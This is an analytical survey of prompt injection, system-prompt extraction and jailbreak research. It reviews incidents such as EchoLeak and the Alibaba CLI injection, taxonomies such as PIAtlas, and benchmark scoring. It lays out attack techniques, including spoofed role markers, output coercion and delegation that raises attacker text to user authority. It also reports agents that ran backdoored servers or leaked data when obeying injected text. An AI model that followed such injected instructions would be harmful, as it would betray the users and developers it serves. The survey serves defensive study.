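Many applications need more ranks than system and user. For example, an administrator and an ordinary member of a group chat both write under the user role, although the developer may want one to outrank the other. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in April 2026 on 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. Each ranked instruction carried a number in the text, and a rule at the top gave priority to the lower number.

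Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%, Qwen3.5-397B 34.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 33.2%, Kimi K2.5 32.7%, Grok 4.20 31.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 25.3%. No one was trying to deceive the models, and all the conflicting instructions were in the same message.

Strict scoring explains part of this. A model passed a task only if it followed every winning instruction. The coding tasks had six of these on average, and the code also had to work. If a model followed each of six instructions 87% of the time, independently, it would follow all six in 43% of tasks. A model that scores near 40% may therefore still judge each conflict fairly well.

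Strict scoring is only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions fixed and went from 6 ranks without conflicts to 12 ranks with up to 11 conflicts. The drop in accuracy ranged from 6.8 points for a small Qwen model to 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The harder prompts also contained more instructions in total, so their length may have contributed. GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% with a lot of reasoning.

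The models were also sensitive to notation. When the researchers replaced ranks, where the lowest number wins, with scores, where the highest wins, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points on the coding tasks. Changing the scores slightly without changing their order still changed the outcome on at least 8% of tasks for five of six models.

This test measures whether a model can apply a ranking given in the text, which is a different skill from recognising the system role. This is why GPT-5.4 can come first in the table above and still fail most of these tasks. The method also assumes that only trusted software writes the ranks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could type a high rank next to a malicious instruction, which would bring back the problem of forged labels.

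### When the user should win

A model that always sided with the system prompt would be a bad assistant, because users have authority over much of a conversation, including its subject and usually its language, length and tone. Suppose the shop's developer writes "keep answers short", and a customer asks for a full explanation of a warranty. The developer would probably want the model to give one, but would not want it to treat the 10% cap as a suggestion. Both instructions are short commands in the same system prompt, so the model has to work out from their purpose which one a customer may change.

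*Control Illusion* makes no such distinction. If the system prompt only sets a minimum length and the user asks for something shorter, a model might reasonably treat the minimum as a default, and the test would count its short answer as a failure. The stressed version makes that reading less plausible. It raised GPT-4o's score by 17 points and Llama-3.1-70B's by about the same amount, but Qwen's by less than two. Even then, only GPT-4o followed the system prompt in more than half of its answers to the short prompts. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the failures, but not most.

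McCauley and colleagues test for the opposite error, excessive obedience to the system prompt, with 299 control cases in which the rule stays in place and the user asks for something it allows. The models handled 96.6% of these correctly on average, so their high scores did not come from refusing everything. Zhang and colleagues build a similar check into their tasks. Models must follow a low-ranked instruction unless a higher-ranked one conflicts with it, so a model that obeyed only the top rank would fail.

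Both checks cover requests that are compatible with the higher-ranked instructions, but not defaults that users may override, such as the shop's preference for short answers. A test of those defaults would have to specify which rules users may change, then count how often the model breaks a fixed rule at a user's request and how often it refuses to change a default.

### Getting the system prompt out

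A customer may ask to read the assistant's instructions without trying to change them. If the model complies, this is called prompt leaking or system-prompt extraction. Extracting the supplier note is an injection, because it overrides the developer's instruction to keep the note confidential. It is not a jailbreak, because the note contains nothing that safety training taught the model to refuse. Extraction would be both if the system prompt contained dangerous material that the model would normally withhold from anyone. If the developer had never asked for confidentiality, a model that recited its instructions would not have overridden anything, though the shop might still regret the leak.

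In November 2026, Serpa and colleagues tested extraction on a much wider range of models than earlier studies, in a project called Nevan. They used the 363 text models in OpenRouter's catalogue, which gives access to models from many providers. The catalogue includes cheap models and ones tuned for role-play as well as the best-known systems.

Each model received a system prompt that contained a random code of 16 letters and digits and ordered the model never to reveal it, even in a translation, a riddle or a game. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to talk the model into revealing the code. The agent wrote only as a user and could revise its approach after each refusal. Software hid the code from the agent and recorded a success only when the exact code appeared in an answer. This rule required no subjective judgment and would exclude plausible codes that a model invented,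 but it would also miss a real code given away in scattered pieces.

The researchers got the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 81.5% (the "eight in ten" of the title). They had failed to get it from another 50 when the study ended, and they discarded the remaining 17. They also succeeded with four models released after they had fixed the list. Of these 300 successes, 170 involved switching to a language other than English, most often French. This doesn't show that French works better than English, since the study wasn't designed to measure the effect of any one technique.

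The title's figure counts models that leaked at least once, not the share of requests that succeeded. This helps to reconcile it with OpenAI's report, which Zhang and colleagues cite, that GPT-5 scored above 99% on tests of the instruction hierarchy such as prompt extraction. If a model leaked in only 1% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. For a developer with a secret to protect, that cumulative risk matters more than the success rate per attempt, because a single leak exposes the secret.

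Serpa and colleagues note that a success shows only that the model ranked a user's request above its system prompt at least once, not that it would do so regularly or produce harmful content. A request that was not tried might have worked on the remaining 50 models. The code was also meaningless, and models might protect a password or a customer's address differently. Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts. The shop's developer could do this by giving the assistant a list of goods that will soon run out and keeping the supplier's name and terms in a database that the model cannot read.

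## What changes when the text comes from a third party?

A customer who extracts the supplier note attacks the shop's assistant directly. A seller can attack it without opening the chat by hiding a command in a product review. The model then receives the command only because an innocent customer asks about the product.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues named this second kind of attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider could redirect Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 search assistant, by placing instructions on a web page. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser, and the instructions affected it even when the user couldn't see them. The researchers also attacked code-completion tools and their own GPT-4 applications.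 They argue that an application that processes untrusted retrieved text is in effect running a stranger's program.

An attacker can place an injection on a website or in a code repository for an application to retrieve, or send it by email. Greshake and colleagues describe attacks that steal data, promote scams or falsify summaries. An email assistant that can read and send messages could spread an injection to other people, as a computer worm does. The attacker may only need to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps. Their demonstrations were qualitative, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

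### Direct and indirect attacks compared

| | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | The user | Someone outside the conversation, such as a seller |
| Who is harmed? | Usually the developer or provider | Usually the user, and sometimes the developer |
| What authority should the text have? | Some, within the limits set by the provider and developer | None by default |
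| Does the user know? | Yes | Usually not |
| What does the attacker gain? | Whatever the assistant can give a user, such as a discount or the supplier note | Use of the victim's access to mail, files and tools, or influence over what the victim believes |

Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may work without any direct input from the user. An assistant that automatically sorts incoming mail, for example, reads every stranger's message.

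The table pairs the author of a text with its place in the input, but this pairing doesn't always hold. Greshake and colleagues mention a trick in which a website adds a hidden prompt to text that a visitor copies. If the visitor pastes the text into a chat, an outsider's words arrive in the user's message. This is a direct injection under Damianakis and Psounis's formal definition, because the text is in the user's message, but they also describe a direct attacker as the end user, and here the end user isn't the attacker.

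The attacker can also be the user, even when the instructions arrive as retrieved data. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports a claim by the company Rein Security that a real shopping assistant's product comparison feature could retrieve outside websites, so a user could direct it to a page with hostile instructions. Rein Security didn't name the retailer, which makes the claim hard to check.

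### A clearer rule, but the same mistake

Customers may change some things and not others, so the shop's assistant has to judge each of their requests by its content. A product review has no authority, so the assistant can report that a review contains a command but should not carry it out, however harmless it seems. In principle, the source of the text is enough to decide this.

A manual that the user has asked the model to follow is a partial exception, because it has only the authority that the user's request gives it.

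In both attacks, the model gives a text more authority than its source has. The forged reasoning described earlier worked both in a user's message and in a web page. A clearer rule doesn't help a model that misjudges the source. Across the 32 configurations that McCauley and colleagues tested, models resisted conflicting instructions from tools less often than those from users.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and adding relevant passages to the model's input. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract internal data from it by sending an email. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that they disclosed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft and published it on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

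*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how several boundaries failed in turn. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could send an employee an email, and Copilot's search could place that email next to confidential documents. Microsoft's injection filter missed the email because it seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Office mail is full of instructions to people, so a filter that blocked every email containing them would be useless.

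In the next and central failure, the model followed the email's instructions and took sensitive data from elsewhere in its input. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Finally, the answer caused the user's browser to send the data to the attacker. Microsoft restricted the links in Copilot's answers and the sites the browser could contact, but the researchers found gaps in both restrictions.

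"Zero-click" means the victim didn't have to open the email or click a link, but they still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, which could happen in ordinary work. Anything in the model's input was at risk, including the chat history and retrieved files. The email could also get Copilot to omit the email from its cited sources, so the answer would give the victim no hint of an attack.

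Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Ravia said that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. That claim comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, but the technical account supports the view that the design was at fault. The attack would have failed if the model had given the email no authority. A secure barrier around Copilot's output would also have stopped it, even if the model had been deceived. Designs that limit an agent's powers are based on this second approach.

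A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request carrying the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, not the victim's browser, so an employer monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

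### Two cases from late 2026

In December 2026, the instructions came from a service that the user had chosen to trust. A developer was using an AI agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider. After about an hour, some routine queries returned a long English text addressed to the agent instead of an answer. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the text contained requests for the user's login name, email and network address, as well as the agent's task, instructions and available tools. The request for the agent's instructions was a third party's attempt at prompt extraction.

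Alibaba Cloud acknowledged the messages. In a statement that IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？* reported on 2 December, the company called them a countermeasure against suspected abuse, triggered by signs such as a high rate of requests. It promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use. This does not fully explain the messages, because the developer later got the same text from a single request that carried the tool's exact identifier. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

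The developer refused to supply the data, and The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had supplied it, so the case is an attempted injection with no proven theft. The connection had a valid certificate from Alibaba Cloud, which identified the sender but gave it no authority over the agent. Users who trust a cloud provider to report on their servers have not asked it to direct their agent.

In the other case, researchers at Salt Labs attacked Manus, an AI agent, through an email. Manus recognised their first hidden instructions as malicious and warned its owner. The researchers then disguised some code, and Manus ran it on its server before giving a warning, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Salt Labs thought the agent was only trying to decode and display the text. If so, ranking instructions correctly would not have prevented the attack,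 because the agent ran the code while trying to read the email. The flaw has since been fixed.

### When the software assigns the wrong role

The software around an agent, often called a harness, rebuilds the model's input at every step and can move text from one role to another in the process. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the harness moves an attacker's text into a role with more authority.

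They rank three levels of authority, tool < user < system. P(c) is the level at which a text c first enters the agent, and P′(c) is the level that the harness later gives it. "Instruction privilege escalation" occurs when

P′(c) > P(c).

Delegation is one way third-party text can gain a user's authority. For example, a coding agent may read a file, which enters at the tool level, and pass a task from it to a second agent. The harness presents that task to the second agent as a user message, so if an attacker wrote the task, even a model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly will obey it. Stored goals and scheduled tasks can have the same effect, because the harness later returns them to the model as if the user had just typed them.

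In one test, OpenAI's Codex agent refused to start a server with an obvious back door when the instruction came from a file. A second agent running the same model started it after receiving the task as a user message. Codex can use a separate model to review risky actions. That model identified the danger but approved the action because the record seemed to show the user's explicit consent.

He and colleagues tested six coding agents on 13 harmful goals, such as stealing credentials or deleting a database. They first tried three known attacks that left the malicious instruction at the tool level, with ten attempts per method. These achieved none of the goals on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, and at most seven on Gemini CLI, the weakest agent. With delegation, the researchers achieved all 13 goals on all six agents, including when automatic review was switched on in the three that offered it.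 Attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time on average once the instruction had reached the user level, and 80.3% of the time when they raised it to the system level.

The first percentage excludes attempts in which the text never reached the user level, so it overstates the chance that a malicious file will succeed. In the Codex comparison, the agents differed in context as well as role. The first had inspected the server before refusing, whereas the second received a short task without that background and ran it directly. The missing context may explain some of the difference in their behavior.

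He et al. distinguish their attack from prompt injection because the model doesn't mistake one role for another. The attack still seems to be an indirect injection under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, because a third party's text overrides what the user wanted. But training the model to recognise roles better would not fix it, because the harness has already discarded information about where the text came from.

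The same sentence in a legitimate file can also have different authority in different harnesses. Codex loads a project's AGENTS.md file, which contains instructions for coding agents, at the user level, while Kimi and OpenCode load it at the system level.

When an assistant saves third-party text to memory, the text's origin can remain hidden when the assistant uses it later. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint. A travel assistant read a web page with hidden text recommending a fake booking provider. A separate program had extracted the page's text without marking which parts were hidden. The assistant stored the recommendation as a fact and repeated it when the user later asked for travel advice.

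A third party can even fake a user's click. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome started built-in tasks after a click without checking that a person had clicked. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that another browser extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar.

### When a third party asks for forbidden output

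If the seller's review asks for bomb-making instructions, the attack is a jailbreak as well as an injection. To succeed, it must get the model to obey a review, which has no authority, and to fulfill a request the model should refuse even from a customer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant obeys commands in reviews 20% of the time and gives a real customer the forbidden answer 5% of the time. If the two obstacles were independent, the review would succeed in 1% of attempts. They may not be, since one disguise could help overcome both. The success rate also reveals little about why an attack failed. A model may refuse to print the instructions because they are dangerous, even though it has mistaken the review's request for the customer's. For this reason, Edelman and colleagues compared forged requests with the same requests from a real user.

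The seller gains little beyond embarrassing the shop if the answer appears on a stranger's screen. A customer who wants the answer has more reason to use this route. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that some applications filtered what users typed but not the text the applications retrieved, so a customer could put the request on a web page and ask the assistant to read it.

With agents, the forbidden output may be an action that benefits an outsider. One goal in He and colleagues' tests was to send a fraudulent password-reset email. None of the six agents sent it when the instruction stayed at the tool level, but all six did after delegation. The second agent may have run the attacker's script without examining it, so the result doesn't show that the model would knowingly write a phishing email.

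### How common are injections on the web?

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web pages, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles about injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, so about one page in 124,000 contained an injection. Searches of two other databases raised the total to 15,387, but those searches looked specifically for injections and so can't be used to estimate how common they are.

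In Common Crawl, 80.6% of the injections came from the sites' own operators. Comments and other user posts, the category closest to the seller's review, accounted for 1.8%. The rest came from contributors such as people posting job advertisements. In the combined collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, and about 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display.

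Many of these texts are attempts to keep AI systems away. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 to identify bots, compared with about 1,500 meant to promote or damage someone's reputation. Jailbreak-style wording appeared in 43% of the texts, but that doesn't mean the people who wrote them wanted dangerous content.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections worked by having 13 models summarise affected pages in 5,200 trials. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received only a page's plain text. It was 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure, which gives the model clues about what a human visitor would see.

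Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for phrases typical of prompt injections. It used its Gemini model to classify the matches and had people review the results. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no absolute count. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions to keep AI agents away, as well as a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious injections looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google still expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents gain more powers.

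Both scans relied on known phrases and would probably miss an injection written like the EchoLeak email, which resembled a note to a colleague. They also covered only public web pages, so they give no estimate of how many injections arrive by email or in shared company documents.

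## How are individual attacks sorted into types?

Listing known attacks, whether to search the web for them or to test a model, requires deciding when two attacks belong to the same type. Researchers disagree about this because they sort attacks by different things: the attacker's goal, the route by which the text reaches the model, the method of finding the text, the weakness in training that the attack exploits, or the way the attack is built. The seller's product review can correctly be labeled a promotion by goal, an indirect injection by route, and a hand-written attack by search method.

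### Goal, route and search method

*SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models* (Rababah, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by goal into jailbreaking, prompt injection and prompt leaking. But it defines injection by method, as overriding the original instructions with untrusted input. A customer who extracts the supplier note overrides the instructions and leaks the prompt, so the attack is both prompt injection and prompt leaking.

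Greshake and colleagues sorted indirect injections partly by route, for example separating text that an application retrieves from text that the attacker sends. This helps a developer decide which inputs to guard, but the same sentence can arrive by either route.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts attacks by how their text was generated. Damianakis and Psounis point out that most hand-written attacks fall into a single category under this scheme, "manual template".

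### Causes in training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) attributed jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how providers train models. They called the first "competing objectives". Providers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets safety against the other two. For example, the attacker may ask the model to begin its answer with cheerful agreement. The model tends to comply because the instruction looks harmless and because refusals rarely follow such an opening in its training text. When the researchers asked for a plain greeting instead, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers.

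The other weakness, "mismatched generalisation", arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form. It could therefore decode a harmful request but fail to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to build new attacks, which succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tried on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacks worked on every prompt taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. The models date from early 2023, but researchers still use their explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines it based on the domains of language that training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*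 (2026) applies mismatched generalisation to combined attacks, on the hypothesis that a model can resist several techniques separately and still fail when an attacker combines them.

The two causes sort attacks only coarsely. A request for an encoded answer to an encoded question can exploit both. Neither cause concerns who wrote the text, since Wei and colleagues did not let their attackers alter the system prompt or the message history. A forged system block is therefore hard to place in their scheme.

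### HackAPrompt's list of techniques

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), by Schulhoff and colleagues, sorts attacks mainly by how the attacker built the text. The researchers collected techniques from earlier papers and added ones they had seen in their competition. Some similar names meant different things, and several techniques had more than one name. "Payload splitting" and "token smuggling", for instance, had nearly the same definition, so the researchers kept only one. They also broke techniques into components and recorded which were kinds or parts of others.

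The result was a list of 29 techniques. Damianakis and Psounis treat it as the main historical reference for sorting attacks by how they are constructed, but note that it predates agents and has no class for social engineering. The list also came from attacks people had already tried, so it offers no principle for deciding whether a technique is missing.

### PIAtlas and its six classes

In October 2026 Damianakis and Psounis proposed such a principle in a taxonomy called PIAtlas. They hold the attacker's request fixed and classify attacks by what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. The classes come from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction. In this account, the model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks the instruction against others, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the situation and chooses the form of its response.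 Each of these decisions depends on a different part of the text, and each class contains the attacks that change one of those parts.

The table applies the classes to a customer's request for 25% off.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Model property it exploits | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Training to follow instructions, with weak separation between instructions and other text | The customer orders the assistant to drop the cap |
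| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Trust in the format of a conversation | The message imitates a system block |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to inspection | An ability to read forms of text that filters and safety training rarely cover | The customer writes the order in a cipher |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Susceptibility to social pressure, learned from human writing, and trained helpfulness | The customer says that a manager approved the discount |
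| Scenario framing | The situation, meaning the world or role | Skill at role play, and safe behaviour tied to the usual assistant role | The customer declares the chat a simulation with no real orders |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Trained response formats, and a tendency to continue an answer once it has begun | The customer demands an answer that opens by confirming the discount |

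The six classes contain 34 techniques, which contain 131 sub-techniques. The scheme does not classify attacks by route, goal or search method. An annotator labels the shortest stretch of text that changes one part, so a whole attack can have labels from several classes. Damianakis and Psounis compare the classes to chemical elements and attacks to molecules.

### Rules for hard cases

Many attacks seem to fit two classes. Most of the rules for choosing between them depend on which part of the text the attacker changed.

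| What the text does | Class | A similar text | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a manager's authority in a sentence | Social engineering | Claims authority with a role marker or a fake tool result | Structural spoofing |
| Says that the customer is a manager | Social engineering | Tells the model to act as a manager | Scenario framing |
| Argues that the model should not refuse | Social engineering | Forbids the model to refuse | Output coercion |
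| Fakes something the assistant has already said | Structural spoofing | Dictates what the assistant says next | Output coercion |
| Asks the model to translate a command | Instruction manipulation | Gives the command in another language | Obfuscation |
| Gives a real-world purpose for the request | Social engineering | Sets the request in a fictional world | Scenario framing |

Annotators first decode any hidden text so that they can read the whole attack. They then test for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing, social engineering and instruction manipulation, in that order. A plain command that meets none of the earlier criteria is classed only as instruction manipulation. If a seller hides a command in a part of a web page that browsers don't display, the hiding counts as delivery rather than obfuscation, because the model still receives ordinary text. Invisible characters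 inside the command count as obfuscation.

By these rules, the CEO and intern in Geng and colleagues' experiment count as social engineering, and Zhan and colleagues' imitated role markers count as structural spoofing. Damianakis and Psounis also classify forged reasoning as structural spoofing, along with many-shot dialogues that appear as fabricated turns.

The boundary between structural spoofing and plain commands fits research on role confusion less well than those examples suggest. An attack counts as structural spoofing if it imitates the conversation's format. But Edelman and colleagues found that some models misattribute text that merely sounds like a user, even when it doesn't imitate the format. Such text would apparently count as a plain command, even though it works by misleading the model about its source. Many-shot dialogues present the reverse problem, because they imitate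 the format but may work by example alone. The classes reliably describe the attacker's text, but the mechanism attached to each is a hypothesis about the model.

### A labelled attack on the shop assistant

Suppose a customer sends the shop's assistant one message that combines four techniques. The table describes them in order, along with what each could still achieve if the model recognised that the whole message came from the customer.

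| Part of the message | Class | If the model knows the customer wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| An imitation of the end of the user's turn and the start of a system block | Structural spoofing | The imitation gains nothing |
| A statement that the 10% cap no longer applies, with an order to grant 25% | Instruction manipulation | The order has only a customer's authority, though models sometimes obey customers over developers |
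| A sentence saying that a manager approved the change after a parcel went missing | Social engineering | The claim may still persuade the model |
| A demand that the answer open by confirming the discount and leave out the shop's rules | Output coercion | The opening may still carry the model past the point where it would refuse |

This message is a direct injection meant to get a discount. Its four class labels would stay the same if a seller put the text in a product review, or if the customer made it a jailbreak by asking for bomb-making instructions.

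All six classes can therefore be used in both families. Most of the 30 methods that Wei and colleagues tested used output coercion or obfuscation. Those two classes, along with social engineering and scenario framing, can work even when the model has no system prompt and there is no doubt about who is asking.

Structural spoofing depends most directly on entanglement, because forging the source of a text is useless against a model that keeps track of the real source. This is also true of jailbreaks that have no developer's rule to override. Ye and colleagues, for example, got models to give dangerous answers by forging reasoning that the models trusted as their own. Instruction manipulation is the next most dependent on entanglement because it includes orders to ignore the developer, but it also includes plain requests for dangerous content, which need no confusion about roles.

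### Labelling 8,663 attacks

Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 8,663 records, most of them attack templates with the request removed. Thirteen benchmarks supplied 4,663 of the records. The other 4,000 were a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their attempts against its defences. The model labelled one record at a time and had to quote the words that justified each technique label. More than 99.5% of the quotations appeared verbatim in the record.

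To check the labels, the first author classified 300 records without seeing the model's answers or the records' sources. The comparison used a score called micro-F1,

F = 2m / (2m + a + b),

where m is the number of labels that both gave, a the number that only the model gave, and b the number that only the human gave. The score was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. The model and the human chose exactly the same set of classes for 87.3% of the records, but the same set of techniques for only 56%. A count of how many attacks use a given technique is therefore much less secure than a count for a class.

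This check shows that a language model can apply the written rules much as one of the people who devised them does. No second person labelled the sample, so the check doesn't show that two independent researchers would agree. The model also tended to add labels that the author did not, and the author judged about one in nine of its obfuscation labels wrong.

### How often classes combine

The median benchmark template used two classes and three techniques. About 38% used a single class, 77% used one or two, and none used more than five. Obfuscation appeared alone in only 4 of the 252 templates that used it, and output coercion in only 3 of 391. Instruction manipulation appeared in 99.2% of the templates, so it does little to distinguish one attack from another. Among the reported pairs that exclude it, the most common were social engineering with scenario framing (482 templates) and structural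 spoofing with social engineering (428).

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attacks usually combine several techniques from only a few classes. That describes the benchmarks better than the competition, where only 22.9% of the labelled templates used one or two classes and the rest used three or more. The shop message above uses four classes, which would be unusual in a benchmark but much less so in the competition, where people were trying to defeat a defence. However, the competition's sample over-represents attempts that got the assistant to send an email.

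The researchers also tested whether attacks built in the same way measurably resemble one another. They used an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and instructed it to represent rhetorical strategy instead of topic. A program then sorted the benchmark templates into 33 clusters without using the labels. Agreement with the labels was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.40 for grouping templates by benchmark alone. But two templates from different benchmarks with identical techniques shared a cluster in only 0.2% of cases, compared with 4.8% for random pairs. The clusters give the taxonomy only modest support because they strongly reflect each benchmark's wording.

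These counts don't measure danger, because they depend on what benchmark builders chose to write and what they published under an open licence. Damianakis and Psounis also labelled thirteen publicly disclosed incidents, assigning at most three classes to each. They classed EchoLeak as instruction manipulation and social engineering, but neither label captures how Copilot retrieved the email and let data out. The labels also don't reflect differences between models. An imitated role marker and a genuine one look identical on the page and get the same class, even though Zhan and colleagues measured large gaps between their success rates on some models.

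### Comparison with earlier schemes

Damianakis and Psounis extracted 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label sets for injections and jailbreaks. They placed 779 in at least one of the six classes. The other 709 described something else, such as a goal or a delivery route. No category required a seventh class.

This check is useful but not independent, because Damianakis and Psounis drew on published attacks when they devised the classes and placed every category themselves. They describe the number six as a heuristic and accept that one could reasonably merge social engineering with scenario framing. Justifying a new class would require attacks that work through a part of the text outside the six, appear in at least three independent sources, and call for a different kind of defence.

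Structural spoofing is the class that earlier schemes include least often. Only 8 of the 29 schemes in the main comparison have a category for it, including MITRE ATLAS but not NIST or OWASP. Part of the reason may be that at least six of the 29 cover only jailbreaks, where researchers have often studied a single user's message and given little thought to forged turns. Yet structural spoofing appeared in 76% of the labelled competition templates, compared with 35% of those from benchmarks. A company that based its tests on one of the other 21 schemes could omit the class of attack that exploits entanglement most directly.

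## How is each family tested, and what do the scores show?

Researchers define success differently for jailbreak and injection benchmarks. For jailbreaks, they check whether the model's answer contains harmful content. For injections, they check whether the model carried out the attacker's task and, ideally, whether it also completed the user's.

### What counts as a success

Ye and colleagues tested forged reasoning on the StrongREJECT benchmark. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) explains that the benchmark consists of requests that a model can satisfy only with specific, harmful information. A second language model judges the answers, using instructions reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). It receives the forbidden request and the answer, and decides whether the answer is a refusal. It then rates how convincing and how specific the answer is, each from 1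 to 5, and chooses the higher rating when in doubt. HarmBench, another common jailbreak benchmark, also uses an automated classifier.

The StrongREJECT judge doesn't receive the system prompt, so it cannot tell whether an answer broke a developer's rule.

AgentDojo simulates a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace and an office with email and calendars. It pairs an ordinary user's task with an attacker's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attacker's text goes where untrusted text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, a program checks the simulated environment to see, for example, whether money has moved. The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), describes 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and the benchmark now has more than 900 pairings.

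InjecAgent checks only whether the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool. In the LLMail-Inject email competition, participants tried to make the assistant take an action its owner had not requested.

The table shows how both kinds of test would score five events in the shop.

| Event | Judge that looks for harmful content | Check on the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| A customer talks the assistant into 25% off | No success | Success |
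| A product review makes the assistant recommend the seller's other goods | No success | Success |
| A customer gets bomb-making instructions by disguising the question | Success | No success, if the program checks only orders and records |
| A product review makes the assistant print bomb-making instructions | Success | Success, if the program also checks the answer |
| A product review confuses the assistant, which neither obeys it nor summarises the reviews | No success | No success, but the customer's task fails |

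OpenAI produced attacks like the first one in a test of an AI-run vending machine built by Andon Labs. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. GPT-Red got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new $100 item for the same amount and cancel another customer's order. None of these actions involved dangerous content, so a judge looking for it would not have recorded them.

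A test that checks an agent's actions can still be a jailbreak test. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentHarm, which gives an agent openly malicious tasks, such as fraud or harassment, and measures whether it refuses or completes them. This is a jailbreak test because the agent correctly treats the request as its user's and only has to decide whether to help.

An agent that did nothing would resist every injection, so *StepGuard* reports both the attack success rate on AgentDojo and the share of user tasks the agent completes. Another benchmark, AgentDyn, includes third-party instructions that the agent needs to follow to do its job, so an agent that ignored everything it retrieved would do badly.

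A prompt injection can also fail because the model isn't capable of the attacker's task, so AgentDojo checks whether the agent can do that task when a user requests it. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that jailbreaks that got past safety training tended to make the model less capable, so it might agree to help and then give a useless answer. Judges that looked mainly for agreement counted such answers as successes.

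### Errors by the judge

Because a judge decides which attempts count as successes, its mistakes change the attack success rate. If the true rate is p, the judge misses a share m of real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures, the measured rate will be

M = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

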